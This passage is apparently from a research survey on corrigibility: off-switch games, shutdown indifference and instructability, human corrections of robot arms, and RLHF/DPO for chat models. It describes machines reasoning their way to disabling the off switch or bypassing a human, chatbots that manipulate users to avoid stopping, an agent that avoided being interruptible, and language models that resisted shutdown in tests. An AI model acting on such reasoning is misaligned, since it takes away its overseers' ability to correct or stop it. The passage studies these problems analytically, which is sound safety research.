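Here π′(U) is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the machine's loss if the human overruled it at random. The first term offsets this loss and is large when the machine is uncertain and the human's choices follow U closely. Neither condition holds for a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

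### The designer's trade-off

A designer might try to preserve the machine's incentive to wait by keeping it unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate a designer who builds a machine for unknown customers. The machine receives a noisy signal of what each customer wants, and the designer can program it to treat the signal as noisier than it is. This makes the machine more uncertain and increases its incentive to wait.

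The machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making an overconfident machine less certain, up to that point, improves its performance and strengthens its incentive to accept oversight. Further uncertainty still strengthens the incentive but reduces the value the machine produces, and the loss is larger when the machine has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

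"The Off-Switch Game" also notes a limitation of the game, in which the human's use of the switch is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might do better to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures how much value is lost over many rounds when a robot obeys. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. One robot always obeys. Another uses all the orders so far to estimate the human's preferences, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate.

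They prove that the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. As the second robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when the order is the best action available. If the human is less rational, the second robot can outperform the obedient one by more in the long run, but it takes longer to do so because her orders are noisier evidence of her preferences.

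Blind obedience therefore limits long-run performance to the level of the human's own decisions. But the proof assumes that the robot correctly models what can matter to the human, and Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it does not. In their simulations, robots whose model lacked some relevant features of the actions obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. For instance, a cooking robot that modelled taste and price but not allergies might treat an order to leave out the nuts as a mistake. Robots whose model included irrelevant features erred towards obedience but eventually reached the best possible performance. This favours the richer model when designers are unsure which features to include.

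Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect a missing feature, using maximum likelihood, a method that picks the preferences under which the observed orders are most probable. A robot using this method should almost always agree with a single order taken alone, since some set of preferences will usually explain it. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period, ten orders in the simulations, and checks whether it would have agreed with each order on its own. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something, and it continues to obey. Robots with this check outperformed those without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. However, the simulated human made only one simple kind of random error, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not behave this way.

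### When the machine sees what the human cannot

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their main example, an assistant helps a user delete files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that suits either the older or the newer version, which only the assistant knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

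| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the human's decision, she cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so she switches the assistant off. On version 2.0, it would be worth +2 on average, so she lets it proceed. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when it has modern code. The human decides rationally in both arrangements, but when the assistant always waits, she makes mistakes because she doesn't know which code it has.

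Garber and colleagues prove that a player who knows everything relevant that the other knows can make all the decisions without loss. An assistant that can report everything it observes can therefore always defer. In the file example, a human who knew the code type would approve only the two matching combinations, so always waiting would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than the assistant can achieve by acting alone.

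Partly improving the human's information can instead make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, one type of code is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and the other is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best arrangement is for the assistant always to wait for her decision. If she sees the whole number, her best rule is to stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1. That rule is right for the second type of code but wrong for the first type on both versions, so the assistant runs the first type without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

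Garber and colleagues construct similar cases in which the assistant defers less when it can send one more message or when it has less information. These existence proofs do not show how often the effect would occur in practice, but they do show that a designer cannot assume an assistant will defer more to a better-informed human.

### Learning preferences from imperfect choices

The off-switch game assumes the machine's uncertainty about the human's preferences, but a real system has to derive it from data. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the machine a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. Her choices are noisy, especially when the recipes are close in value. The machine estimates her preferences from these choices, then decides whether to replace her usual recipe with a new one,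 keep the old one, or let her choose.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. Machines that kept a distribution over the human's possible preferences sometimes deferred to her. A machine that kept only a single best estimate, as they say an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. This second result follows from their proof that a machine certain of the human's preferences will not defer to her if she can make errors, so the simulations illustrate it more than they test it. They describe every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which overstates the danger in some cases because the machine could also choose to do nothing.

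"The Off-Switch Game" adds that asking may have a cost, such as the human's time. A machine with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a rational human, because it has nothing to gain by asking. An uncertain machine may stop asking too. In the earlier example, asking a human who never errs is worth only 0.5 to a machine at p = 0.95, so the machine would not ask if the cost were higher than that.

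Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who selects both options when their values are too close to tell apart. Waiting for the human then has two possible values, and the machine needs a rule for comparing them with the single value of its best alternative. Under a cautious rule, it waits only if the worse value is at least as good as that alternative, while under a permissive rule the better value is enough. The machine's behaviour can therefore depend on which rule the designer chose, even with the same human and the same data.

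Forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare can also make a machine defer to them less. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that a person forced to make such a choice may choose differently the next time, and that a machine will then treat her as less rational than she is. In the earlier example, this would raise the machine's estimate of e and shorten the period in which it waits for her. The paper proposes letting people answer that they cannot rank the options.

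### Making a machine indifferent to the button

Before the off-switch game proposed uncertainty as a basis for accepting shutdown, *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) set out a broader goal. The paper calls a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. A corrigible system should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it creates.

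One approach, utility indifference, gives the machine extra reward when someone presses the off switch. The extra reward equals the reward the machine would expect if nobody pressed the switch, minus the reward it expects from shutting down. If the machine expects 8 from the task and 0 from shutting down, a press adds 8. The machine then expects 8 either way, so it has no reason to prevent or provoke a press.

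In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) explain why this falls short of corrigibility. A machine compensated in this way plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It has no reason to maintain equipment it uses only during shutdown, to make sure the human has the information she needs, or to avoid building helper programs that ignore the button. The warehouse robot that does not put down its load before a nightly shutdown has the same weakness.

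In a later variant, causal indifference, the machine plans both for the case where the human orders a shutdown and for the case where she does not, ignoring any influence it might have on which occurs. It therefore has a reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working and to avoid building helpers that would not stop. It still has no reason to keep the human properly informed.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

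Carey and Everitt propose a definition that depends on how the machine behaves, whatever its internal objective. Their example is a chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could keep a user from leaving by shaping the conversation, or ignore her request to stop by opening a new window. A machine is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

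- Obedience: whenever the human requests a shutdown, the machine and any helpers it has created shut down.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, stopping has a higher expected value than continuing.
- Caution: shutting the machine down has an expected value of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral outcome.

Caution prevents a machine from making itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never have reason to turn it off.

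Together, the conditions guarantee that the machine does not harm the human on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the machine to stop, and the obedient machine does. The result is therefore at least as good as shutting down every time, which caution ensures is not harmful.

A machine might instead stop at the right moments without listening to the human. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user into giving the opposite of the right instruction and then does the opposite of what she says. The chatbot stops when it should, as long as it has worked out what she values. But if she changed her mind and simply wanted it to obey her, it would leave her worse off than if it had shut down. They prove that the machine's obedience and the human's vigilance protect her when her preferences change, provided the change does not make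 her less vigilant.

Their analysis also exposes a weakness in relying on uncertainty to make a machine defer. A machine that correctly learns what the human wants may shut down at the right times. But if its initial model excludes her true preferences, it may ignore her instructions, so they fail to correct the error. Milli and colleagues' robots with missing features failed in a similar way.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions. It is sound, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowledge of what the human values. They acknowledge that a designer with that knowledge could build a machine to pursue those values directly, and would need a shutdown instruction much less. They suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and penalties for effects that are hard to reverse. The conditions also do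 not rule out all manipulation. A machine could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might still let it continue because the benefit outweighed the harm.

### Putting deference first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) removes the dependence on uncertainty by rewarding deference directly. It proves that no single reward can ensure corrigibility in every environment where the machine can shut down, tamper with its reward, or reach disasters that the reward wrongly scores as good. It then replaces the single reward with five separate terms, in order of priority: deferring to the human, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

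The designer weights the terms so that gains on lower-ranked terms cannot make up for a loss of deference. Suppose task rewards lie between −10 and 10, and the weights are 43 for deference, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 1 for the task. Waiting scores +1 on deference and acting scores −1, a difference of 86 after weighting. Acting can outscore waiting by at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on low impact and 20 on the task, a total of 85. Waiting also preserves access to the switch, so the machine waits no matter how confident it is about the task.

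Learning therefore does not make the machine less deferential in this design, but the machine can perform worse. In the earlier example, a machine at p = 0.95 with a human who errs 10% of the time would earn 9 on average by acting and 8.5 by waiting. Nayebi's machine would wait, losing an average of 0.5 each time. It could avoid some such losses by telling the human what it has observed. In the file-deletion example, full communication makes waiting the best policy.

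Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, because a machine can defer perfectly to someone who makes harmful decisions, and a helpful machine can refuse to defer. His guarantee of benefit therefore relies on two of Carey and Everitt's conditions, that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average.

In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues start from an impossibility result by Thornley and reach a similar design. A machine that prefers the shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, and a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the preference depend on the human's instruction. When she says to shut down, shutting down takes absolute priority over the task, and when she says to continue, the machine prefers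 to stay on. They give the instruction infinitely greater weight than the task, so no task reward could outweigh it, whereas Nayebi's finite weights work only because he caps the task reward. They also note that several language models have acted against shutdown instructions in tests.

Both designs leave open how to get the priorities into a real system. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that preferences that change with the instruction are hard to learn from examples. Nayebi shows that if a system learns his five terms with some error, the probability of a safety failure stays below a limit proportional to that error. The limit is useful only if the errors are small compared with the gaps between the weights, and it does not cover an attacker who rewrites the system. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever stop being corrigible.

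## Robot arms corrected by hand

In the off-switch game, the human can only allow an action or stop it, but a person supervising a robot arm can also take the controls and show the arm what to do instead. Orseau and Armstrong looked for agents that learn nothing from such a takeover. Roboticists usually want the arm to learn from it, because it shows where the arm went wrong and one way to correct the mistake.

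### Taking over the arm

During training, the arm repeatedly attempts a task, such as pushing a memory card into its slot on a motherboard, while a person watches. She often holds a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper in whichever direction she pushes it. While she is pushing, her commands replace the policy's. When she lets go, the policy continues from wherever she left the arm.

The system records the camera images, the arm's position, each action and whether the person or the policy chose it. Developers can use these recordings to train the policy to imitate the person, which assumes that her actions are good. They can instead ignore her actions and treat the takeover as a penalty for what the arm was doing just before, which assumes only that she steps in at the right moments. They can also store her actions as experience and judge them by the outcome of the task, or use them as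 hints about where the arm should explore.

### Imitation and the length of the task

The simplest way to teach an arm is to collect demonstrations and train the policy to copy them, a method called behavioural cloning. The demonstrations contain only the situations that a competent person gets into. A small error takes the arm into a situation they don't cover, where it is more likely to err again. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, explain that the total error can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

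Suppose a robot arm makes a wrong move on 1 step in 1,000 in familiar situations, but its first wrong move puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it gets every remaining step wrong. It makes about 4.9 wrong moves on average in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task. The average nearly quadruples because a longer task gives the arm more chances to make a first wrong move and more steps to get wrong afterwards.

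With DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the error grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The robot runs its own policy, an expert gives the right action for each situation the robot reached, and the developer retrains the policy on the old and new examples together. The examples then include situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. If the arm in the example learns to recover from a wrong move at the next step, it averages 0.1 wrong moves in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

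Experts find it awkward to name the right action for an arm that is already moving. A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the expert take over whenever she sees fit, and only the steps she controls become new training examples. This changes which situations enter the data, but Luo and colleagues consider the essential argument the same.

The argument promises only that the arm will come close to the expert. In the version that Luo and colleagues prove, the arm's shortfall from the best possible performance has this upper limit:

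arm's shortfall ≤ expert's shortfall + δε/(1 − γ)

Here ε is how often the arm's action differs from the expert's, δ is how much worse an action must be before she steps in, and γ is the discount factor. More corrections can reduce ε but not the expert's own shortfall, so an arm that copies her perfectly still repeats her mistakes.

### Corrections as experience

Reinforcement learning can get past that limit because it values a step by what the step leads to, whoever took it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built at Berkeley that applies this to corrections. An image classifier rewards the arm only when the task is complete. The learning algorithm is off-policy, like the Q-learning that Orseau and Armstrong proved indifferent to interruptions, so it can learn from actions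 the arm's policy did not choose.

HIL-SERL keeps two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other collects the arm's experience during training. The person's corrections go into both, while the arm's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its data from each store, so human steps make up a far larger share of the batches than of the total data. The algorithm does not have to copy those steps, because if the arm later finds a quicker way to succeed than a person's correction, the quicker way gets the higher value.

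Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes for each and aiming for a similar number of interventions. They then tested each policy 100 times on each task. Five of the tasks show the range of results.

| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
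| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Threading a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

Every task except the timing belt took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Over twelve tasks, imitation had an average success rate of 49.7% and HIL-SERL 100%. Two of the tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, were too fast for people to intervene usefully, so the imitation policies learned them from demonstrations alone. On the other ten, where both methods received corrections, imitation averaged 54%.

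HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt against HG-DAgger's 9.6, because the algorithm discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.99, success is worth 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.61 after 50, so training favours quicker methods even if nobody has demonstrated them. HG-DAgger does not reward speed and reproduces the person's pace.

During training, HIL-SERL's success rate rose to 100% as its intervention rate fell to zero. HG-DAgger's intervention rate did not fall steadily. An intervention rate can fall without the robot improving, as it did with the agent that learned to avoid the only state where an operator could interrupt it. In these experiments, the operators also decided when to step in less. The separate test attempts are better evidence of performance. By the formula for trials without failures, 100 successes in 100 attempts support a failure rate below about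 3%. The robot also assembled a complete IKEA shelf in all ten attempts, which supports a failure rate below about 26%.

Luo and colleagues also trained the system without corrections but with 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard panel, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the arm failed at all three tasks. Corrections therefore mattered most in tasks where the arm had to keep adjusting its movements to what it saw. The experiment does not show whether much longer practice could have replaced them.

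Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the arm's value estimates too high, especially early in training. The can-collecting robot's estimates also became too high when its caretaker sent it home to recharge. Luo and colleagues had better results when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left the arm to explore.

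### The takeover as a penalty

HIL-SERL rewards the arm for completing the task, and the developer has to train a classifier to detect completion. RLIF, which appeared a year earlier, needs no task reward. It assigns a reward of −1 to the arm's last step before a person takes over and 0 to every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that people rarely interrupt.

Noticing a mistake can be easier than correcting it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated her would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas one that treated her intervention as a penalty would learn to avoid situations in which she has to brake.

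This is the basis for the claim that RLIF can exceed the person who intervenes. The proof separates her actions from her judgement, which it represents as a reference policy that she uses to assess the arm. The limit on the arm's shortfall is then

arm's shortfall ≤ the smaller of (shortfall of her actions, shortfall of her judgement) + δε/(1 − γ)

A person who recognises good driving but drives badly can still train a good driver. The guarantee is better than DAgger's only if she judges driving better than she drives.

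In the simulated experiments, a program played the expert, with one policy for acting and a separate value estimate for deciding when to step in. When the expert's action was better than the learner's by more than a set margin, the program intervened with a probability of about 95%. Scores are scaled so that a reference expert gets 100. On a task of making a two-legged figure walk, RLIF scored 103 when trained with an expert that scored about 20, compared with 12 for HG-DAgger. When the same expert intervened at random times, RLIF scored only 19. The improvement came from the timing of the interventions, and Luo and colleagues found that performance fell as they made the value estimate behind that timing less accurate.

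RLIF did not always outperform its expert. On a task of turning a pen with a robotic hand, training with an expert that scored about 10 produced a policy that scored 64, but training with an expert that scored about 90 produced one that scored 88.

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success after six rounds of training, about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. These trials show that an arm can learn from real takeovers. They do not test the claim that a learner can exceed its supervisor, because the operator could presumably do both tasks. The penalty gives the arm an incentive to avoid being stopped, which safe interruptibility removes.

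### Labelling every correction as good

HIL-SERL and RLIF train small networks for one task at a time. RECAP, from the company Physical Intelligence, applies corrections to a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train two-armed robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

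The robot learns a task from demonstrations. It then attempts the task many times, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who can take over, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 300 steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 240, the robot has made 60 steps' worth of progress in 50. The difference, +10, is called the advantage of the robot's actions over those 50 steps.

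Amin and colleagues turn this number into a label, "positive" or "negative". They usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts is positive. They train the policy to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, they always give the policy the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that went with better progress.

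Amin and colleagues don't apply this calculation to corrections. They label every correction positive, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well. Suppose an operator takes 50 steps to free a jammed box flap, and the prediction falls only from 300 to 290. The usual calculation would give an advantage of −40, but the policy learns to treat those steps as good. That may be right if the robot could not have freed the flap at all, but it also teaches the robot to work at the operator's pace.

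Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over is disruptive, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections cannot improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone, and leave the finer points to reinforcement learning.

In the company's own tests, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as it had before practising on the robot, both for espresso and for a varied load of laundry, and it failed about half as often. The espresso data came from 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections, and the varied laundry data came from 450 without help and 287 with corrections.

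The paper does not compare training with and without corrections on the same task, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the corrections. The nearest evidence comes from a simpler laundry task with only T-shirts and shorts. The robot practised this task without corrections, in two rounds of 300 attempts, and completed about 50% more items per hour. Amin and colleagues explain that the robot was by then almost as fast as the person who had demonstrated the task, which made it hard to correct. Gains were larger on the tasks with corrections, but those tasks were also harder and left more room to improve.

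In another experiment, a robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it often got wrong. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment, so the experiment cannot serve as a test of training without corrections.

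More corrected practice did not steadily improve performance either. In box assembly, each round combined 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its starting level after the second. In every round, Amin and colleagues retrained from the original general-purpose model on all the data collected so far, because they found this kept the policy from drifting. This resembles rolling back the model's learned parameters while keeping the data from its earlier attempts.

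### When people take over and how well they correct

The methods so far rely on different assumptions about people. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested these assumptions in a pilot study before designing their own method. Eight people with experience controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL's method. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded across the 24 runs. The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to score both the arm's actions and the people's.

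When people took over, the arm had usually stopped making progress or lost ground over the preceding steps, but its current action was about as good, relative to the best one available, as at other moments. People seemed to respond to a recent lack of progress rather than to a single bad move.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built a predictor on this basis, using the change in estimated value over nine steps. On held-out data, it identified 61% of takeovers, while a predictor that reacted to a single bad action identified 45%. Only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the stall predictor were real takeovers, compared with 11% for the other predictor, and the rest were false alarms. Much of the timing of takeovers therefore remained unexplained.

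The simulated experts in RLIF reacted to single actions. If real people wait until the arm stalls before taking over, the penalty falls on the last step of the stall and reaches the move that caused the stall only indirectly, through later updates. The simulated results may therefore overstate how much an arm can learn from when real people take over.

The corrections were also often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how long the task would take after each human action, relative to the best action in the same situation. The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. If the best action would leave 20 steps to go, an average correction would leave about 63. In 30% of the stretches that people controlled, the arm ended up further from success than when they took over.

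Even so, the person's action was better than the one the arm would have taken in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant. The equipment may explain some of the clumsiness, since people steered the simulated arm with a knob while watching two camera views. But demonstrations scored better than corrections, which fits the remark by Amin and colleagues that taking over mid-task is disruptive.

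Third, people's corrections differed from what the arm finally learned to do. In the same situations, the final policy chose actions with values at least as high as those of the people's actions. Many tasks have several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and a supervisor cannot see which one the arm is converging on. If she keeps pulling it to the left while it is learning to grasp from the right, her corrections may interfere with the learning even if each one is sensible.

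### Loosening the hold of imitation

These findings suggest that strictly imitating corrections could hold the arm back, because it would take on the person's slowness and mix her solution with its own. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, argue that strict imitation can lower the final performance of reinforcement learning, while adding corrections to the data without distinguishing them from the rest makes learning slow. They propose varying the strength of imitation with the situation.

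They recorded 20 demonstrations of a person hanging up a decorative knot. The person picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but her movements varied widely at the points that needed precision. In their method, SiLRI, a network learns the average human action μ(s) in each situation s and the spread σ(s) around it. The arm's action must then satisfy

distance between the arm's action and μ(s) ≤ κ·σ(s)

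where the designer chooses the constant κ (kappa). With κ at 1, if people's movements in some situation vary by about 1 mm, the arm has to stay within 1 mm of their average. If they vary by 8 mm, it can move up to 8 mm away and follow its own value estimates. A second network sets the strength of the penalty in each situation, raising it when the arm exceeds the limit and lowering it when the arm is within it.

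Consistency is an imperfect sign of quality. If people always approach a slot slowly, they are consistent, so SiLRI would hold the arm to their pace. Wide variation may also mean there are two good solutions, as with the left and right grasps. The average would then fall between them and fail, though the wide spread would at least loosen the limit.

In their own tests on real robots, Zhao and colleagues report that SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, 18 minutes sooner. They also report 100% success on longer tasks where other reinforcement-learning methods struggled. The difference in time is evidence that careless use of corrections slows learning, but it does not by itself show that HIL-SERL would have ended with a lower success rate after more training.

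### A bonus for following the person

Q-OIL uses corrections to guide exploration. Every step that a person controls earns a small bonus on top of the task reward, for example 0.025 where success earns 1. The bonus encourages the arm to try what the person did, but it will not outweigh a task reward that favours something else strongly enough. RLIF, by contrast, penalises the arm's step before the person takes over.

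A bonus of this kind can easily reward the wrong action. Suppose the arm jams a peg against the edge of a hole, and a person takes over for ten steps. With γ at 0.99, the ten bonuses are worth about 0.24 at the moment she takes over. An ordinary critic includes the value of the next state in the value of the current action. Once the arm has learned to repeat the person's steps, the critic therefore adds about 0.24 to the value of the action that jammed the peg, and the arm would learn to jam it.

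Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two critics:

task critic's target = task reward + γ × task critic's estimate for the next step

optimistic critic's target = task reward + bonus + γ × task critic's estimate for the next step

The policy learns from the optimistic critic, which uses the task critic's estimates of future value. The task critic is trained without the bonus, so each of the person's steps gets the 0.025 bonus only once, and the jam that came before gets nothing extra. In simulations, the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew. On a small grid, the single-critic version raised the value of every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal.

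The bonus fades without a preset schedule. The algorithm draws its training data evenly from all the steps it has stored, so the share of training steps with a bonus equals the share of all steps so far that people have controlled. If people control 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none of the next 90,000, that share falls from 20% to 2%. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that the optimistic critic approaches the task critic and leaves no lasting bias.

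That conclusion holds better on average than in individual cases. When the arm later repeats a person's action by itself, the new record has no bonus and dilutes the old record. But an action that only the person took keeps its full bonus in the data. The standard version of Q-OIL also includes a mild imitation term whose weight stays fixed at 0.1.

Four human supervisors trained simulated arms on two tasks using six methods, in 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. On a real arm, with one person supervising three tasks, its success rates were 10–50% higher and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

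Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve large pretrained models on two-armed tasks. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation never succeeded. The robot poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 with the other method. If the two methods were equally good at pouring, chance would produce a gap at least that large in Q-OIL's favour about 9% of the time. On the backpack task, people controlled 18% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25% with the other method. On the pouring task, they controlled 11% with Q-OIL and 24% with the other method.

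In the simulated tests with real supervisors, HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed, although their developers had reported success rates of up to 100%. The settings differ, and HIL-SERL's original training ran for an hour or more per task. But each team also tested its own method against rivals it had set up itself, and no independent group took part in any of these results. Because training was so short, the Q-OIL comparisons measure how quickly an arm learns with a person's help and are weak evidence of how well it would eventually perform.

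The choice of simulated supervisor affects the outcome too. When Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the human supervisors with a program that reacted to single bad actions, HG-DAgger ranked higher than it had with people. HIL-SERL did better with a program that intervened at random. The six methods ranked in the same order as with human supervisors only when the program responded to stalls.

Imitation methods were the most sensitive to the quality of the corrections. With a simulated supervisor that always completed the task, most methods reached high success rates, and HG-DAgger did about as well as the best. As the supervisor became less skilled, every method did worse, but the methods that imitated it declined more than Q-OIL.

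## Chat models corrected after training

Most people who correct a chat model read two answers and choose the one they prefer. They don't write a better answer themselves, whereas a person who corrects a robot by moving its arm shows it a better movement. The developer then uses many of these choices to change the chat model's probabilities.

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Correction happens in post-training, which covers everything developers do to the model after that. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, much as a robot arm does in behavioural cloning. Developers then train the model on people's preferences, which is often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

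### From comparisons to new probabilities

*C2-DPO* (2025) sets out the standard method in two stages. In the first, a separate network called the reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. If A's reward is 1 higher, the predicted chance is about 73%.

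In the second stage, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence, known as KL divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The designer chooses β (unrelated to the β in the off-switch game), which sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model was trained only on answers like those the original model writes, so its scores for very different text may be wrong.

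*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the exact solution to this problem:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the top line over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a bad answer to some prompt with probability 0.10, the reward for that answer is 1 lower than for the rest, and β is 0.25. The formula multiplies the odds of the bad answer by exp(−4), or about 0.018, so its probability falls about fiftyfold, to about 0.002. A handful of test runs will almost certainly miss a failure this rare, but a service that answered the prompt a million times would still give about 2,000 bad answers.

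The remaining bad answers result from the training objective, not from a defect in the training. Removing them completely would raise the average reward by 0.0020 but the penalty by 0.0025, so the model would score worse on the designer's own objective. As long as β is above zero and the rewards are finite, every answer that the original model could give keeps a probability above zero.

To bring the bad answer down to one in a million, the designer could lower β to about 0.086. But β applies to every difference in reward, including differences between good answers. If two good answers were equally likely at first and one has a reward 0.2 higher, they end up with a split of 69 to 31 at a β of 0.25, and 91 to 9 at 0.086. Lowering β to suppress the bad answer therefore also suppresses acceptable answers that people liked slightly less. Keeping β at 0.25 would instead require a reward gap of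 2.9, which would mean that people rejected the bad answer in about 95% of comparisons.

*Direct Preference Optimization* also introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. The formula can be rearranged to give the reward gap between two answers using only their probabilities before and after training. In the example, good answers were 9 times as likely as bad ones before training and 491 times as likely afterwards. The odds rose by a factor of 54.6. The natural logarithm of 54.6 is 4, and multiplying it by 0.25 gives the reward gap of 1. DPO can therefore adjust the chat model directly until its probabilities imply the choices people made.

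The formula describes an ideal in which training can change each answer's probability separately. A real network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers, so making one answer rarer can alter answers to unrelated questions.

### Losses and gains in ability

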